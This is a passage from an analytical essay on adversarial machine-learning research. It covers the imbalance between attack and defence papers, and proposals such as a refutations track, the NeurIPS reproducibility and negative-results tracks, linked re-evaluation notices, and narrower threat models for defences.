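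The first ratio depends heavily on which surveys are included. Before duplicates are merged, the 16 surveys cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to 1. Leaving out the survey on black-box attacks, which cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, lowers the ratio to 1.10. Leaving out only the survey on certified robustness, which cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, raises it to 1.92. Zhang's only stated criteria for choosing the 16 are their subject and the standing of the venues.

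Surveys also cite only the papers their writers found worth citing, so their citations don't cover everything researchers produced. Recent papers are under-represented because surveys take time to write and publish. The gap between attack and defence papers seems to narrow after 2022, but Zhang warns that this probably reflects that delay.

The imbalance also varies by venue. Among the cited papers from the four leading security conferences, attacks outnumber defences by between 1.95 and 3.5 to 1. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which published the thirteen defences re-tested in 2020, defence papers slightly outnumber attack papers. These figures do not include how many papers of each kind the conferences rejected, which would be more direct evidence of a bias.

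Attack papers can outnumber defence papers even if researchers rarely re-test defences. Zhang's attack category includes stealing models, working out whose data a model was trained on, and new attacks on undefended models. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 estimate of ten defence papers for every re-evaluation could therefore still be right.

Zhang's argument about standards doesn't depend on the count. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across models, datasets and adaptive attackers without reducing accuracy or speed much. For example, some attacks reconstruct training data from the updates that a model's users send to a central server. These attacks often work best when an update is based on a single training example. An attack paper can report just that case, but a defence has to work for updates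 based on any number of examples.

Much of this asymmetry arises because a claim of robustness covers every attack within the threat model. Attack papers that claim a danger to real systems should still have to test realistic conditions, and Zhang is right that many don't. Reviewers can also demand overly strong claims while being too lenient about the evidence for them. Carlini complained in 2020 that they rejected defences that lacked spectacular results under every threat model, which in practice favoured papers whose claims were false.

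(Zhang doesn't want fewer attack papers, and leaves open what would encourage better defences. Zhang also considers the objection that the real shortage is of engineering to turn existing defences into usable protection, and partly accepts it.)

### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want the main machine-learning conferences to create a separate track for papers that criticise published work, including the critics' own. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is correct, substantive, constructive and significant. The criticised researchers could respond, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper, as a journal does with an erratum.

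They prefer "refutations" to "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still misleading. For example, the 80% robust accuracy reported for thermometer encoding was reproducible but far too high.

One objection is that conferences already accept important refutations. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper under criticism and occasionally have ties to it. They compare their proposal to NeurIPS's datasets and benchmarks track, which the conference created because its ordinary reviewing gave people too little reason to do that work.

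Critics might also use the track for petty or hostile attacks, or publish refutations that are wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention the re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere", the first version of which contained a bug. Wrong refutations are less of a risk for adversarial examples than for most subjects, because a successful attack is easy to check. A bigger problem may be the requirement of significance, which depends partly on how influential the criticised paper is. Researchers would still get little credit for re-testing an obscure defence, which nobody else is likely to check.

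Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2025, but as of October 2026 no conference seems to have created a track with the proposed name.

### What NeurIPS has adopted

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 as an exercise in which researchers picked a paper and tried to reproduce it, and in 2026 it became an official track of the NeurIPS conference. In the announcement, *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS acknowledges that the field's usual standard of novelty doesn't reward such work, and calls a careful, well-documented failure to reproduce a result "a genuine contribution to the literature".

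NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* gives re-tests of broken defences only a limited outlet. A study must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It then gets a presentation at NeurIPS but does not appear in the conference proceedings. The study must also concern papers published since 2025 at leading machine-learning conferences or journals, which excludes ME-Net and logit pairing by date, and Sabre by both date and venue. A re-test of a recent language-model defence could qualify, since the call covers failures to reproduce and tests of how far a claim generalises, though it doesn't mention stronger attacks. NeurIPS planned to announce the accepted papers on 7 October 2026, so it is too early to judge how many re-test defences.

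NeurIPS (2026) also introduced "Negative Results" as one of five contribution types that researchers can choose when submitting to its main track. In principle, this answers Carlini's complaint that a designer who breaks their own defence has nothing to publish. But NeurIPS requires high significance and originality, and neither of its two examples re-tests a single paper. One proves that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, and the other overturns a common belief about why neural networks generalise. A designer whose defence failed for a familiar reason, such as a masked gradient, would probably not qualify.

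### Linked notices and narrower claims

A notice on the original paper linking to its re-evaluation would help readers more directly than a new track, because they would see it without searching. Someone would have to decide which re-evaluations deserve a link and update the notice if a re-evaluation turns out to be wrong. Judging by the logit pairing case, the notice should give the model, threat model and new figure instead of the single word "broken". RobustML and RobustBench already list later attacks alongside many defences, but on their own websites, where someone reading the paper won't see them. The NeurIPS call and announcement for the reproducibility track don't promise such a link.

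In 2020, Carlini suggested that reviewers should accept defences with more limited threat models. He knew of several good papers of this kind that conferences had rejected. A smaller claim is easier to test thoroughly, which would ease the burden that Zhang describes. However, designers could define the threat model to exclude whatever attack works. Sabre's designers did something like this when they put gradient-free attacks outside theirs. Carlini anticipated this problem by allowing defenders to limit the attacker's abilities, such as access to the weights, but not the choice of attack. A defender therefore can't assume that an attacker who has the weights will use PGD.

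The limits also have to be stated precisely. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's criticism of InstaHide, a method for hiding private training data. Its designers called it private without defining what that meant, so nobody could refute the claim by showing that an attack violated the definition.

Conferences could accept narrower claims without adding a new track, but reviewers would have to change what they reward. The closest of the five NeurIPS types is "Use-Inspired", for work on the needs of a specific real application. A defence built for one application might fit there, but one that only assumes a restricted attacker would still compete in the general category.
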